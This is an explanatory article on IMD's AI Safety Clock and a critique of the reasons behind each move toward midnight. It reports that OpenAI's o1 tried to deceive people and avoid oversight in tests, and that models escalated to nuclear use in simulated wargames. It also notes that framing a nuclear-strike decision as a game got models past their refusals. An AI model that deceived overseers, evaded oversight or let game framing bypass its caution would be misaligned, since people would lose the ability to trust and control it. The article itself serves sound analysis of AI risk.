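# The IMD AI Safety Clock and its updates since December 2024

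## What is the AI Safety Clock, and what has it read?

The AI Safety Clock is a symbolic gauge of how close the world is to artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Michael Wade, a professor of strategy at IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, created the clock, and IMD has published it since September 2024. The closer the hand is to midnight, the greater IMD judges the danger to be. IMD borrowed the idea from the otherwise unconnected Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used since 1947 to dramatise the threat of nuclear war.

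The AI Safety Clock launched at 29 minutes to midnight (IMD, 2024) and has moved closer to midnight four times. It moved in December 2024 (IMD, 2024), in February and September 2025 (IMD, 2025), and again after that (IMD, 2026).

| Date | Clock time | Minutes to midnight | Where IMD gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 23:31 | 29 | IMD, launch announcement |
| 18 December 2024 | 23:34 | 26 | IMD, article of that day |
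| 25 February 2025 | 23:36 | 24 | IMD, article of 19 September 2025 |
| 19 September 2025 | 23:40 | 20 | IMD, article of that day |
| 16 March 2026 | 23:42 | 18 | IMD, article of that day |

The clock almost certainly launched in September 2024, although Wade gave the month as October in IMD's *AI on the brink* (4 November 2024). The launch announcement is dated September, and IMD repeated that date in December 2024 and March 2026. In *I Launched the AI Safety Clock*, an October 2024 article for the magazine TIME, Wade also wrote that he had introduced the clock "last month". He misdated another event in the November article, placing the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill in October when it came in September.

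The exact day of the February move comes from a single source, IMD's account from seven months later, and a search found no announcement from February itself. The closest substitute is a copy of IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page from 12 May 2025, which shows 24 minutes and the reasons for it but no date.

IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page still showed 18 minutes on 5 September 2026, and searches up to early December found no later change. The questions and answers further down the page still give 29, the figure from the launch. If IMD has not moved the clock since, the reading has now stayed the same for more than eight months, longer than the gap between any two earlier readings.

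IMD's Global Center for Digital and AI Transformation, which Wade directs, produces the clock. Wade wrote the December 2024, September 2025 and March 2026 articles with Konstantinos Trantopoulos, an advisor and research fellow at IMD who also works with executives and private equity investors. When the clock launched, the centre and Wade's chair both had TONOMUS, a subsidiary of the Saudi development NEOM, in their names. By September 2026, the clock's page no longer mentioned TONOMUS.

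### What midnight stands for

IMD defines midnight as the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" (UAGI) becomes dangerous to humanity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. UAGI is IMD's term for AGI without human control.

IMD defines UAGI in two ways. The short definition is autonomous AI that operates without human oversight and could cause significant harm. The longer, more demanding one describes a system that excels at cognitive tasks, adapts to new situations, carries out complex operations unsupervised in a wide range of environments, and can act physically. Many definitions of AGI leave out physical action, but IMD includes it because it considers a system more general as it learns to deal with the physical world.

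Neither version requires the AI to rebel. A capable system that people had stopped supervising would fit the short definition if it could do enough harm. At the launch, though, IMD described the danger more darkly, as AI that could "in effect wield its own power".

The definition of midnight has changed. At first it was the point when UAGI could inflict "significant harm on humanity". Wade raised this in TIME to "existential risks", which normally means threats to humanity's survival. By September 2025 IMD was describing the moment when UAGI could become uncontrollable or "dangerously misaligned with human interests". A power cut that killed thousands would meet the first description but not the second. All three use the word "could", so midnight marks the point where a catastrophe becomes possible, which may be well before one happens.

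The minutes also do not represent calendar time. IMD says it does not claim to predict UAGI, and compares trying to do so to betting on a lottery without being sure that a ticket exists. It distinguishes the clock from personal estimates by well-known people, such as the 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years that it attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, or Elon Musk's 20–30% chance of an existential catastrophe. IMD regards most such estimates as speculative opinion and its own approach as more rigorous, though its team also collects and analyses these estimates.

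### Sophistication, autonomy and execution

IMD judges how far the clock is from midnight by tracking three dimensions of AI. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems. Autonomy is how far it works without human input. Execution is how far it can act on the physical world, including infrastructure and weapons, though IMD also puts social networks in this category.

Wade's TIME article illustrates what each meant in 2024. For sophistication, he pointed to AI that outperformed people at recognising images and speech, had mastered the board game Go, and could pass business school exams and Amazon's coding interviews. His examples of autonomy were more modest: driverless cars making decisions in traffic, and YouTube's and Amazon's recommendation algorithms. He thought full autonomy was still some way off. For execution, he cited autonomous drones and AI that helped to manage energy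 use and financial trading, but he judged that AI was not yet built into power grids, markets or weapons deeply enough to run them alone.

IMD argues for watching all three together because each makes the others more dangerous. In its example, a highly sophisticated AI finds a weakness in the financial markets. If the AI can only report the weakness, a person still decides what to do about it, but an AI that also has autonomy can exploit it before anyone else knows it is there. Execution determines how much of its plan an AI can carry out. IMD imagines an AI in charge of energy grids or transport networks that can both devise a complex strategy and execute it, possibly causing mass casualties. Without execution, IMD says, even a very sophisticated and autonomous system poses only a limited risk.

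That reasoning is closer to multiplying the three factors than to adding them, though IMD does not put it in those terms. In the November 2024 article, Wade called the link to the physical world "perhaps the most alarming factor" and compared the possible effect of uncontrolled superintelligence on world politics to that of nuclear weapons.

IMD's more concrete examples of convergence come from robotics. A robot with a model that handles language, images and touch together can hear a spoken command, find the object by sight and adjust its grip by feel. IMD also cites Robot Utility Models, a research project in which robots completed tasks in unfamiliar places without extra training. Other examples show AI slowly entering critical infrastructure. The company Atomic Canyon was working with Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States to train a model on nuclear data, at first only to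 improve text searches. China was speeding up the use of humanoid robots to maintain power grids and nuclear plants. IMD worries that a simple maintenance tool of this kind could become a "Trojan horse" that brings AI into critical decisions without anyone really deciding that it should.

IMD focuses mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it considers them the most capable general-purpose AI available. A program like AlphaFold may be extraordinary at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it does only that task.

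### A clock with one hour on it

The dial runs from 11 pm to midnight, so its 60 minutes cover the whole range of risk. IMD cited this in December 2024 to explain why a three-minute shift, a twentieth of the scale, was "a major bump."

Wade wrote in TIME that if uncontrolled AGI is on the horizon, "we are now about halfway there". This describes the hand's position on the clock's 60-minute dial, not a probability. At 29 minutes to midnight, the hand had covered 31 minutes, or 52% of the dial. At 18 minutes to midnight, it has covered 42 minutes, or 70%.

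Wade also divided the risk into phases. The Indonesian trade magazine InfoKomputer reported four (low, medium, high and critical), with the world then entering the third. This matches Wade's statement in the launch announcement that "we are moving from a time of medium risk to one of high risk". IMD does not appear to have published the boundaries in minutes. If the phases are equal, which is a guess, each would last 15 minutes. High risk would then start at 30 minutes to midnight, one minute before the launch reading, which fits Wade's remark. Critical risk would start at 15 minutes to midnight, three minutes beyond the present reading.

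### How IMD sets the hand

IMD says it combines automated monitoring with human judgement. A proprietary dashboard tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, along with expert reports, and IMD's researchers add their own desk research. At the launch, IMD also said the clock was based on an analysis of technologies and announcements from over 3,500 companies and governments, according to Electronics Media's *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*, which appears to be the text of a press release.

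On the technical side, the team looks at language models, AI chips, robotics, weapons, critical infrastructure and agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It also looks at rules, including laws, treaties and the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. IMD tracks voluntary guidelines as well because they can become law, and gives the example of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, which referred directly to guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. IMD says it assesses such guidelines differently from formal regulation.

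Experts then weigh all this. IMD defends using their judgement by citing forecasting research, which it says shows that combined assessments from people with different expertise are more accurate, especially when each person works independently. It also argues that relying on one method would be riskier, since nobody may be able to tell in advance which method is best. IMD says the numbers are meant to show trends and start discussions.

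IMD expects only regulation to move the clock's hand back. Wade says on the clock's page that effective rules could "slow down or even reverse the clock's progress". He was more definite in November 2024, when he wrote that the clock moves away from midnight each time governments put meaningful guardrails in place. He said that California's veto had brought midnight closer and that the European Union's AI Act had helped to push it away. IMD did not publish a separate reading for either event.

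### What Wade wanted from it

"The IMD AI Safety Clock is designed to raise awareness, not alarm," Wade said in the launch announcement. He called the risk serious but said the world was "not past the point of no return". In TIME he said his goal was to make clear that the dangers of uncontrolled AGI "are real and present". IMD took the project to the mainstream press because it wanted to reach the public and policymakers as well as its usual audience of business leaders.

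The harms IMD warned of at the launch, as reported by Electronics Media, include AI controlling conventional, nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and disrupting financial markets, infrastructure, ecosystems and political systems. Wade also cited harms that had already happened, including a 2022 deepfake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to call for surrender. The video did not require AGI, and Wade used it to argue that AI was already doing damage while still largely under human control.

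His main remedy was an international body to monitor AGI development, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He argued that AI crosses borders as nuclear technology does, so a single country that built AGI without proper safeguards could expose every other country to the consequences. He also argued that states would race each other without agreements that set clear limits. In the November article, he specified that the body would audit AI systems and enforce safety standards.

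He also wanted developers to build in "kill-switches" from the start, or backdoors that would let people step in when a system behaved unpredictably. California's bill had contained such a provision. He wanted companies to set up internal controls and put risk experts on their development teams from the outset. IMD is more doubtful about another common safeguard, requiring a human to stay "in the loop". The EU's AI Act requires human oversight in some cases, but people make mistakes and come to rely on the machine, and IMD asks which human the rule means and at what stage that person should act.

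Wade acknowledged that such proposals had opponents. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had warned that the state's bill could curtail innovation, and Christian Klein, chief executive of the German software company SAP, had told the Financial Times that regulating AI would badly damage Europe's competitiveness. Wade answered that the aim was not to stop innovation. He said that stronger rules would need international cooperation to overcome this resistance, and that without it companies could go "regulation shopping" in countries with looser laws.

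## Why did the clock move to 26 and then 24 minutes?

IMD moved the clock from 29 to 26 minutes to midnight on 18 December 2024, and to 24 minutes on 25 February 2025. The main reasons for the first move were new AI agents and AI companies' deals with the US military. Before the second move, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released cheap, powerful models that anyone could download, and a new US administration had begun to undo AI regulation.

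In December 2024, IMD moved the clock forward three minutes, which it called "a major bump" and which cut the time left by about a tenth. IMD said that risk had risen in sophistication, autonomy and execution, and it singled out agents and military uses. It did not say how much each reason contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given product launch counted for a minute or a few seconds.

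### Agents that could use a computer

The best evidence for the December move was that AI was becoming more autonomous. In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which let its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing. The model could now fill in a form itself instead of only telling someone how to do it. IMD acknowledged that the feature was experimental and prone to errors.

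Microsoft's ten agents for Dynamics 365, its business software, had narrower abilities but were closer to everyday office work. They handled tasks in areas such as sales, customer service, finance and supply chains, and could start a task when the data changed, without a person asking.

Much of the rest of IMD's list was plans and market signals. OpenAI intended to launch Operator, an agent for online transactions, in January 2025. Amazon was turning its voice assistant Alexa into an agent. IMD also cited data from PitchBook showing that investment in start-ups focused on agents had risen 81.4% in a year. These plans and investments show that companies were trying hard to develop agents, but they don't show how well the agents could work alone.

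IMD also appears to have misattributed a project, or at least worded the item badly. Immediately after describing Swarm, OpenAI's experimental framework for coordinating several agents, it mentioned "the pilot program, Hierarchical Autonomous Agent Swarms (HAAS)", as if OpenAI ran that too. HAAS belongs to daveshap, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the catalogue entry Ecosyste.ms' *OpenAI_Agent_Swarm*. The project's name on GitHub, OpenAI_Agent_Swarm, may explain the confusion.

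HAAS used OpenAI's tools to arrange agents in a hierarchy, according to SourcePulse's *OpenAI_Agent_Swarm*. A "Supreme Oversight Board" of AI agents sat at the top. Executive agents below it turned its instructions into plans, and agents in the upper tiers could create other agents for particular jobs or shut them down. The project aimed for full autonomy, and its principle was "Move Fast, Break Stuff". Swarm was OpenAI's own project, but Ecosyste.ms lists it as an "educational framework". Computer use and Microsoft's agents did not depend on HAAS, so the case for the December move is nearly as strong without it.

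### Deals with the military

IMD based its assessment of execution on several agreements and appointments. Anthropic had partnered with Amazon Web Services and the data company Palantir to offer its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. Meta had changed its rules to let the military use its Llama model. OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and partnered with the weapons maker Anduril.

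IMD dated the Anduril partnership to November, but the companies announced it on 4 December 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) and the copy of their announcement in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). The error doesn't affect the reading, because the deal still came two weeks before the move. Nakasone's appointment is a bigger problem, because OpenAI made it in June 2024, three months before the clock launched, and the 29-minute reading should already have included it.

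The Anduril deal was also more limited than IMD's warnings about an arms race might suggest. In December 2024 it was still a plan, with no weapon in use. The companies intended to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats, Axios reported, to protect US and allied forces from drone attacks. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said the work would help operators make faster and more accurate decisions, which implies that people would still make them. IMD's worry about "ceding control to autonomous systems" is still reasonable, because an operator with only seconds to respond to a drone may have little choice but to approve the machine's recommendation.

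In the same article, IMD described its third dimension, execution, as the links between AI and critical infrastructure. It gave no new example of AI in a power grid, water system or transport network, so its case for a rise in execution relied only on military examples.

### Chips, reasoning and forecasts

Competition to make AI chips was a less direct reason. OpenAI planned to have its own chips by 2026, Amazon wanted to rival Nvidia, and Huawei was trying to mass-produce a new chip by early 2025 despite US sanctions. IMD expected this competition to lead to more powerful models. The clock's page gives a second reason to watch chips, which is that a country's ability to make advanced AI weapons increasingly depends on its access to semiconductors. IMD puts Taiwan's share of world semiconductor production at 60% and warns that a conflict there could shift the balance of power in military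 AI.

On sophistication, IMD pointed to OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem in a "chain of thought" before it answers. IMD also noted that o1 had tried to deceive people and avoid oversight in controlled tests. IMD had already called o1 "a profound step" towards general problem-solving in the questions and answers that accompany the original 29-minute reading, so it is the test results that could have justified a further move.

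IMD also listed what prominent people had said about AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it feasible within five years on existing hardware, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it could arrive by 2026 or 2027. Hinton, who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics, told CNN that he worried about AI "getting out of control". These are odd reasons for moving the clock, given that IMD dismisses most such predictions as speculative. The statements may be good evidence of what the speakers believed. Altman and Amodei could also see unreleased models, but both had a commercial interest in promoting their companies.

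### A veto in California and an election

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a real change since the launch, when IMD had counted the bill among several promising efforts at regulation. The bill would have made developers test advanced AI models and build in kill switches.

IMD had a technical reason to like SB 1047. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of how much calculation is done. IMD pointed out that developers can cut this figure by using less precise whole-number arithmetic, often without making the model much worse. SB 1047 counted whole-number operations too, which would have made this workaround harder to use.

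The other political reasons were mostly predictions about what would happen after Donald Trump, who had won the November election, took office in January. IMD expected his administration to scrap President Biden's executive order on AI, withdraw from international AI agreements and tighten export controls on China. It saw the choice of the investor David Sacks for "AI and Crypto Czar" as a sign that regulation would be light. It also expected Elon Musk to use his influence to promote open models and fewer restrictions, although he had publicly supported SB 1047 that August.

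The list also included a letter that Senator Ted Cruz sent to the US attorney general on 21 November. Cruz said foreign groups, including the UK-based Centre for the Governance of AI, were pushing the United States towards European-style rules, and asked for an investigation into whether they should have registered as foreign agents. IMD took the letter as a sign that US policy was turning inward, which would make global standards harder to agree on. This matters to Wade because his main proposed remedy is an international body.

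### Is it dangerous to let anyone download a model?

IMD's December list of reasons began with Nvidia's NVLM 1.0, a language and image model designed to compete with systems such as GPT-4. IMD calls NVLM "open-source", but "open-weight" is more precise. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Fully open-source AI would also include the code and information needed to build it.

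A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw a model. It loses that control once people download the weights, and they can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accepted that openness had served software well, but argued that the risks of releasing some future models could outweigh the benefits. They thought developers could get many of those benefits in other ways, such as by giving selected researchers access.

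Defenders of open models answer that secrecy is also dangerous. In October 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signatories argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Outside researchers can examine an open model without asking its maker's permission, and smaller companies can build on it, which makes it harder for a few large ones to control the technology. The signatories admitted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones.

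The two sides are partly worried about different things. Someone could believe that open weights make an uncontrolled AI more likely but a dangerous concentration of power less likely. The clock measures only the first risk. IMD did mention benefits, including wider participation and more room for small developers, but its method has no way to weigh them against the risk in minutes. Open weights also don't fit neatly into the clock's three dimensions. IMD later classified them under sophistication, although publishing a model does not improve its reasoning.

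The danger added by openness depends on the model. NVLM was not close to uncontrolled AGI, so its release mattered mostly as a precedent. The argument for caution gets stronger as models improve, because a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release cannot take the weights back.

By 2026 the argument had become largely about China. In July the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the US government to do more to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models in the United States, according to Semafor's *AI is driving geopolitical instability, officials warn* (2026). The announcement of a relatively powerful open-source model from China had increased American concern. Both companies sell access to closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, so they had a commercial interest as well as a safety argument. A US restriction would not affect copies in other countries.

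### Five reasons for February

IMD moved the clock again after ten weeks, this time by two minutes, nearly the same pace as before at about a minute a month. Its five reasons appear on its clock page from May 2025 and in its September 2025 article. IMD gave few names and no figures to support them. The examples in the last column fit IMD's descriptions but are not its own.

| Reason | Whom IMD named | Example from the time (not IMD's) |
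|---|---|---|
| Cheap, powerful open-weight models | DeepSeek | In December 2024 DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million |
| New agents | OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity | On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator to US customers on its $200-a-month plan |
| Huge investment | The United States and China | On 21 January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on US AI infrastructure over four years |
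| US deregulation | The Trump administration | On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order of October 2023 |
| Companies' shift from safety to commerce | "Big tech", but no particular company | On 4 February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons |

DeepSeek gave IMD a much better example of the open-weight problem than NVLM had. The $5.6 million covers only the computing for V3's final training run, not earlier research, failed experiments or staff, so a newcomer could not have built the model for that sum. Still, Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. If good models become cheap, more groups can make them, and governments can no longer control the technology by supervising a few rich companies.

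Cheap training also weakens rules based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this amount as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, times the number of pieces it trains on. For V3, which was then one of the strongest open models in the world, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

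With Operator, OpenAI turned one of December's plans into a product. Operator could use websites in its own browser, but it handed control back to the user for steps such as logging in or entering payment details. IMD later wrote that by February autonomy "had clearly become a defining concern". Operator only partly supports that claim, because OpenAI designed it to leave some of the riskiest steps to people.

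Stargate's $500 billion was an announced plan, not money already spent. IMD counted both the falling cost of AI, as seen with DeepSeek, and countries' vast spending on it as dangers. The two are compatible because low costs let more groups catch up, while large budgets let the leaders move further ahead. IMD's main concern was the rivalry behind the spending, which it said reduced the incentive to care about safety. IMD's president, David Bach, called the period "a geopolitical arms race" in IMD's September article and said that "when speed and dominance are prioritized, safety becomes the casualty."

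The end of Biden's order confirmed what IMD had expected in December. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It had not let officials stop a release, so the government lost a source of information but no power to block releases. In Europe, meanwhile, the AI Act's first bans took effect on 2 February. Wade had said that the Act helped push midnight away, but IMD did not mention the bans among its reasons for the February update. That may have been reasonable, since the bans covered practices such as social scoring, which have little to do with uncontrolled AGI.

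IMD offered the least support for its claim that companies were turning away from safety. Google's decision on weapons fits the claim well. But on the same day, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a stronger version of the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from advanced models. IMD says this framework is one of the company policies it tracks.

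## Why did it move to 20 and then 18 minutes?

IMD moved the clock from 24 to 20 minutes to midnight on 19 September 2025, its largest move so far, and to 18 minutes on 16 March 2026. In September it pointed mainly to AI in weapons and to companies giving AI agents to their whole workforce. By March it was also worried that the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop limits on military use of their models.

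IMD sorted the September reasons by sophistication, autonomy and execution, again without saying how much each contributed.

### Four minutes in September 2025

On sophistication, IMD named three very different systems. OpenAI released GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, in August 2025. Google DeepMind unveiled Genie 3, a "world model" that generates interactive simulations, so an AI agent could practise in a simulated warehouse before working in a real one. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model was an experimental system for structured problems, with only 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. Its developers trained it separately for each type of puzzle, such as sudoku or mazes. It was an odd choice because IMD pays little attention to AlphaFold on the grounds that it does only one task. IMD gave no test results for any of the three.

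On autonomy, IMD listed products for building and running agents. Amazon's Strands Agents is an open-source kit for developers, Databricks' Agent Bricks helps companies test and refine their agents, and ServiceNow's AI Agent Orchestrator coordinates groups of agents in IT, human resources and customer service. IMD's main example was the American bank Wells Fargo, which partnered with Google Cloud in August 2025 to introduce agents throughout the company. IMD called this proof that autonomy in business was now "operational". But a company can introduce agents throughout its business without letting them do much on their own.

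Some of these products also help people keep control. Nvidia's toolkit monitors agents, and IMD praised Salesforce's Agentforce 3 as the "gold standard for trust and control". José Parra Moyano, a professor of digital strategy at IMD, acknowledged this emphasis on control but said "giving work to the agents implies delegating". A company saves little time if someone checks every step, so it has a reason to check fewer.

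Models could now carry out sophisticated cyberattacks instead of only advising on them. This development was more serious, but IMD gave it less space. It offered no example, but Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. IMD also warned about Youmio, a blockchain network that gives agents their own memory and digital wallets, because an agent with money could act without oversight and do financial damage.

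IMD's evidence on execution was mostly about weapons. Ukraine was seeking billions in investment for an arms build-up that included home-made drones. Chinese technology companies and universities were developing AI for the People's Liberation Army, and China's military parade that September featured uncrewed vehicles, AI drones and underwater combat systems. The parade is evidence that China has these machines, but not that they can choose targets without a person. IMD also cited a humanoid robot shop that China opened in August, which it described as the world's first, but this is even weaker evidence.

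IMD's December 2024 case had lacked a link to critical infrastructure. The US AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, provided one by calling for AI across such infrastructure. The plan also called for secure-by-design systems and a centre where operators could share information about threats. IMD treated the plan as raising the risk, citing experts who feared opaque governance and attacks on the AI systems.

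Misiek Piskorski, another IMD professor of digital strategy and its dean of executive education, described the three dimensions coming together, saying AI systems could now "reason, act independently, and execute decisions in both digital and physical domains". He said business leaders therefore needed to understand AI. No single system in the article clearly did all of this. GPT-5 had no body, and IMD offered no evidence that the robots and drones could reason as well as GPT-5.

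### Two minutes in March 2026

The March update covered October 2025 to March 2026. IMD highlighted four flagship models that appeared within 25 days: xAI's Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google's Gemini 3 on 18 November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December. After Gemini 3 topped the rankings, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo. This is good evidence of the race that worries IMD.

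Chinese open-weight models were also catching up. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking outperformed GPT-5 on some tests of reasoning and agents, IMD wrote, and by the end of 2025 people on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, were downloading more of them from China than from any other country. Weibo's small VibeThinker-1.5B beat much larger models at some mathematics and coding tasks after $7,800 of post-training, which refines an already trained model. That sum excludes the cost of the original model.

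IMD called the arrival of agents in mainstream software the period's "most defining shift". Microsoft put agents in the Windows 11 taskbar, Google let office workers build them without programming, and GitHub let developers run several at once. But IMD had already written in September 2025 that agents had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment", and it used almost the same words the following March. Use had grown in between, but IMD seems to have moved the clock twice for the same milestone.

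Some other reasons IMD gave in March also predated its September reading. The Pentagon awarded its contracts of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in July 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and IMD had already counted the revocation that February. Trump's December 2025 order, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, was new.

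IMD contrasted this with the European Union, where it said the AI Act had "moved from statute to enforcement". The Act's first bans had applied since February 2025 and its fines since that August, so the main change in the six months IMD reviewed was that national authorities were gaining powers to enforce them. In December, Finland became the first country to give its authorities full powers. The Act exempts AI that countries use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so even strict enforcement would do little about the military risks that dominated IMD's case.

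Some of the items IMD cited had little to do with uncontrolled AI, such as 4,000 job cuts at the payments company Block and a UN finding that automation threatens women's jobs more than men's. These are real social harms, but an AI can replace an office worker while remaining entirely under its owner's control.

### Would AI start a nuclear war?

One of IMD's most alarming claims was that AI models had used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

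On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and announced an intention. It then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. The 95% is therefore a figure for games, and the rates for individual models were lower:

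| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. These percentages mean that a player used tactical weapons in 32 of 42 cases, or 76%.

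Some of this escalation was accidental. To simulate the confusion of war, Payne gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way after it chose a less extreme action, whereas Gemini chose all-out war itself. Since the table includes GPT-5.2's accidents, it may also include accidental uses of tactical weapons.

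GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit, so a safety test without a deadline could have made it look much more cautious than it was. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing.

IMD also wrote that the models showed "no sense of horror" at nuclear escalation. Payne's own summary, quoted in Belshaw's *It's so over*, was slightly milder. He found "little sense of horror or revulsion" at the prospect of all-out nuclear war. Payne treated GPT-5.2 as a partial exception because it tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid cities. Still, IMD's description was broadly right, as Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

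It is unclear how much this tells us about a real crisis. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The rules also rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and in some scenarios a model was told that its opportunity might not come again. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes an exercise in which two simulated nuclear powers avoided war in the first two rounds, when the players set their own goals.

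Framing the decision as a game may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in a board game. This could mean that the models treat a game as only a game, or that a user can get around their caution by calling a real decision a game.

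IMD listed the study among its examples of AI in weapons and infrastructure, which fall under execution. But the models didn't control any weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He is concerned about intelligence analysis and decision support, where armed forces already use AI and a model's bad advice could influence a person under pressure. The study is better evidence of how models reason, which falls under sophistication.

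### How much has AI improved Ukraine's drones?

IMD wrote that Ukraine made 4.5 million drones in 2025, up from 2.2 million the year before, and that AI navigation had raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. A reader could easily conclude that millions of drones were now hitting their targets because of AI.

The 4.5 million matches the number of first-person-view (FPV) drones that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine planned to buy in 2025, according to its *Ministry of Defence plans to procure 4.5 million FPV drones*. A pilot steers an FPV drone through a live video feed. On 24 December 2025, the defence minister expected the armed forces to have received about 3 million by the end of the year, the Kyiv Independent reported in *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*. Total production may have been higher, since Ukraine makes other drones too. For 2024,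 Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022* (2025) gives 1.7 million, which is lower than IMD's 2.2 million.

The success rates appear in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. They are estimates from interviews with Ukrainian military officials and drone makers, some of whom sell the technology. "Success" means a hit within a reasonable distance of the target, which may not destroy a tank. The improvement is smaller for the best pilots, who already succeed 30–50% of the time without AI.

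Few drones had the technology when CSIS did its research. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones that year, so about 0.5% of them had it. If AI raised the success rate of those drones from 15% to 75%, the average for the whole fleet would rise by only 0.3 percentage points (0.5% × 60).

AI guidance has since become much more common. Trench Art, a publication about the war, reports that Ukraine widely adopted it for short-range FPV drones in 2025. IMD was therefore right that AI was changing the war by March 2026, although its numbers don't show how much.

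The AI's role is also limited. In a typical system, the pilot finds a target and locks on to it, and the software then steers the final approach even if Russian jamming cuts the connection. CSIS found that people still decided what to attack. Partial autonomy in a lethal weapon is a good reason for concern, but it is still some way from a machine choosing its own targets.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

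In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the Pentagon an "AI-first warfighting force". xAI agreed to put its Grok model on classified networks without usage restrictions. Anthropic would not accept unrestricted use of its models, and in late February the Pentagon gave it until the end of the week to agree. IMD reported that if Anthropic refused, it could lose its contract and the government could label it a supply chain risk. The government might also invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry.

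Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying the company "cannot in good conscience accede". He objected to two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which he said were beyond what today's technology could do safely and reliably. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the public dispute was about these two exceptions. IMD described the demand too broadly, as the removal of "all safety guardrails".

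IMD's account also stops too early. On 27 February, more than two weeks before the clock moved, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. These events strengthen IMD's case, because other companies could now see what might happen if they refused. On the other hand, Anthropic, a leading developer, had kept its limits on autonomous weapons despite the government's actions.

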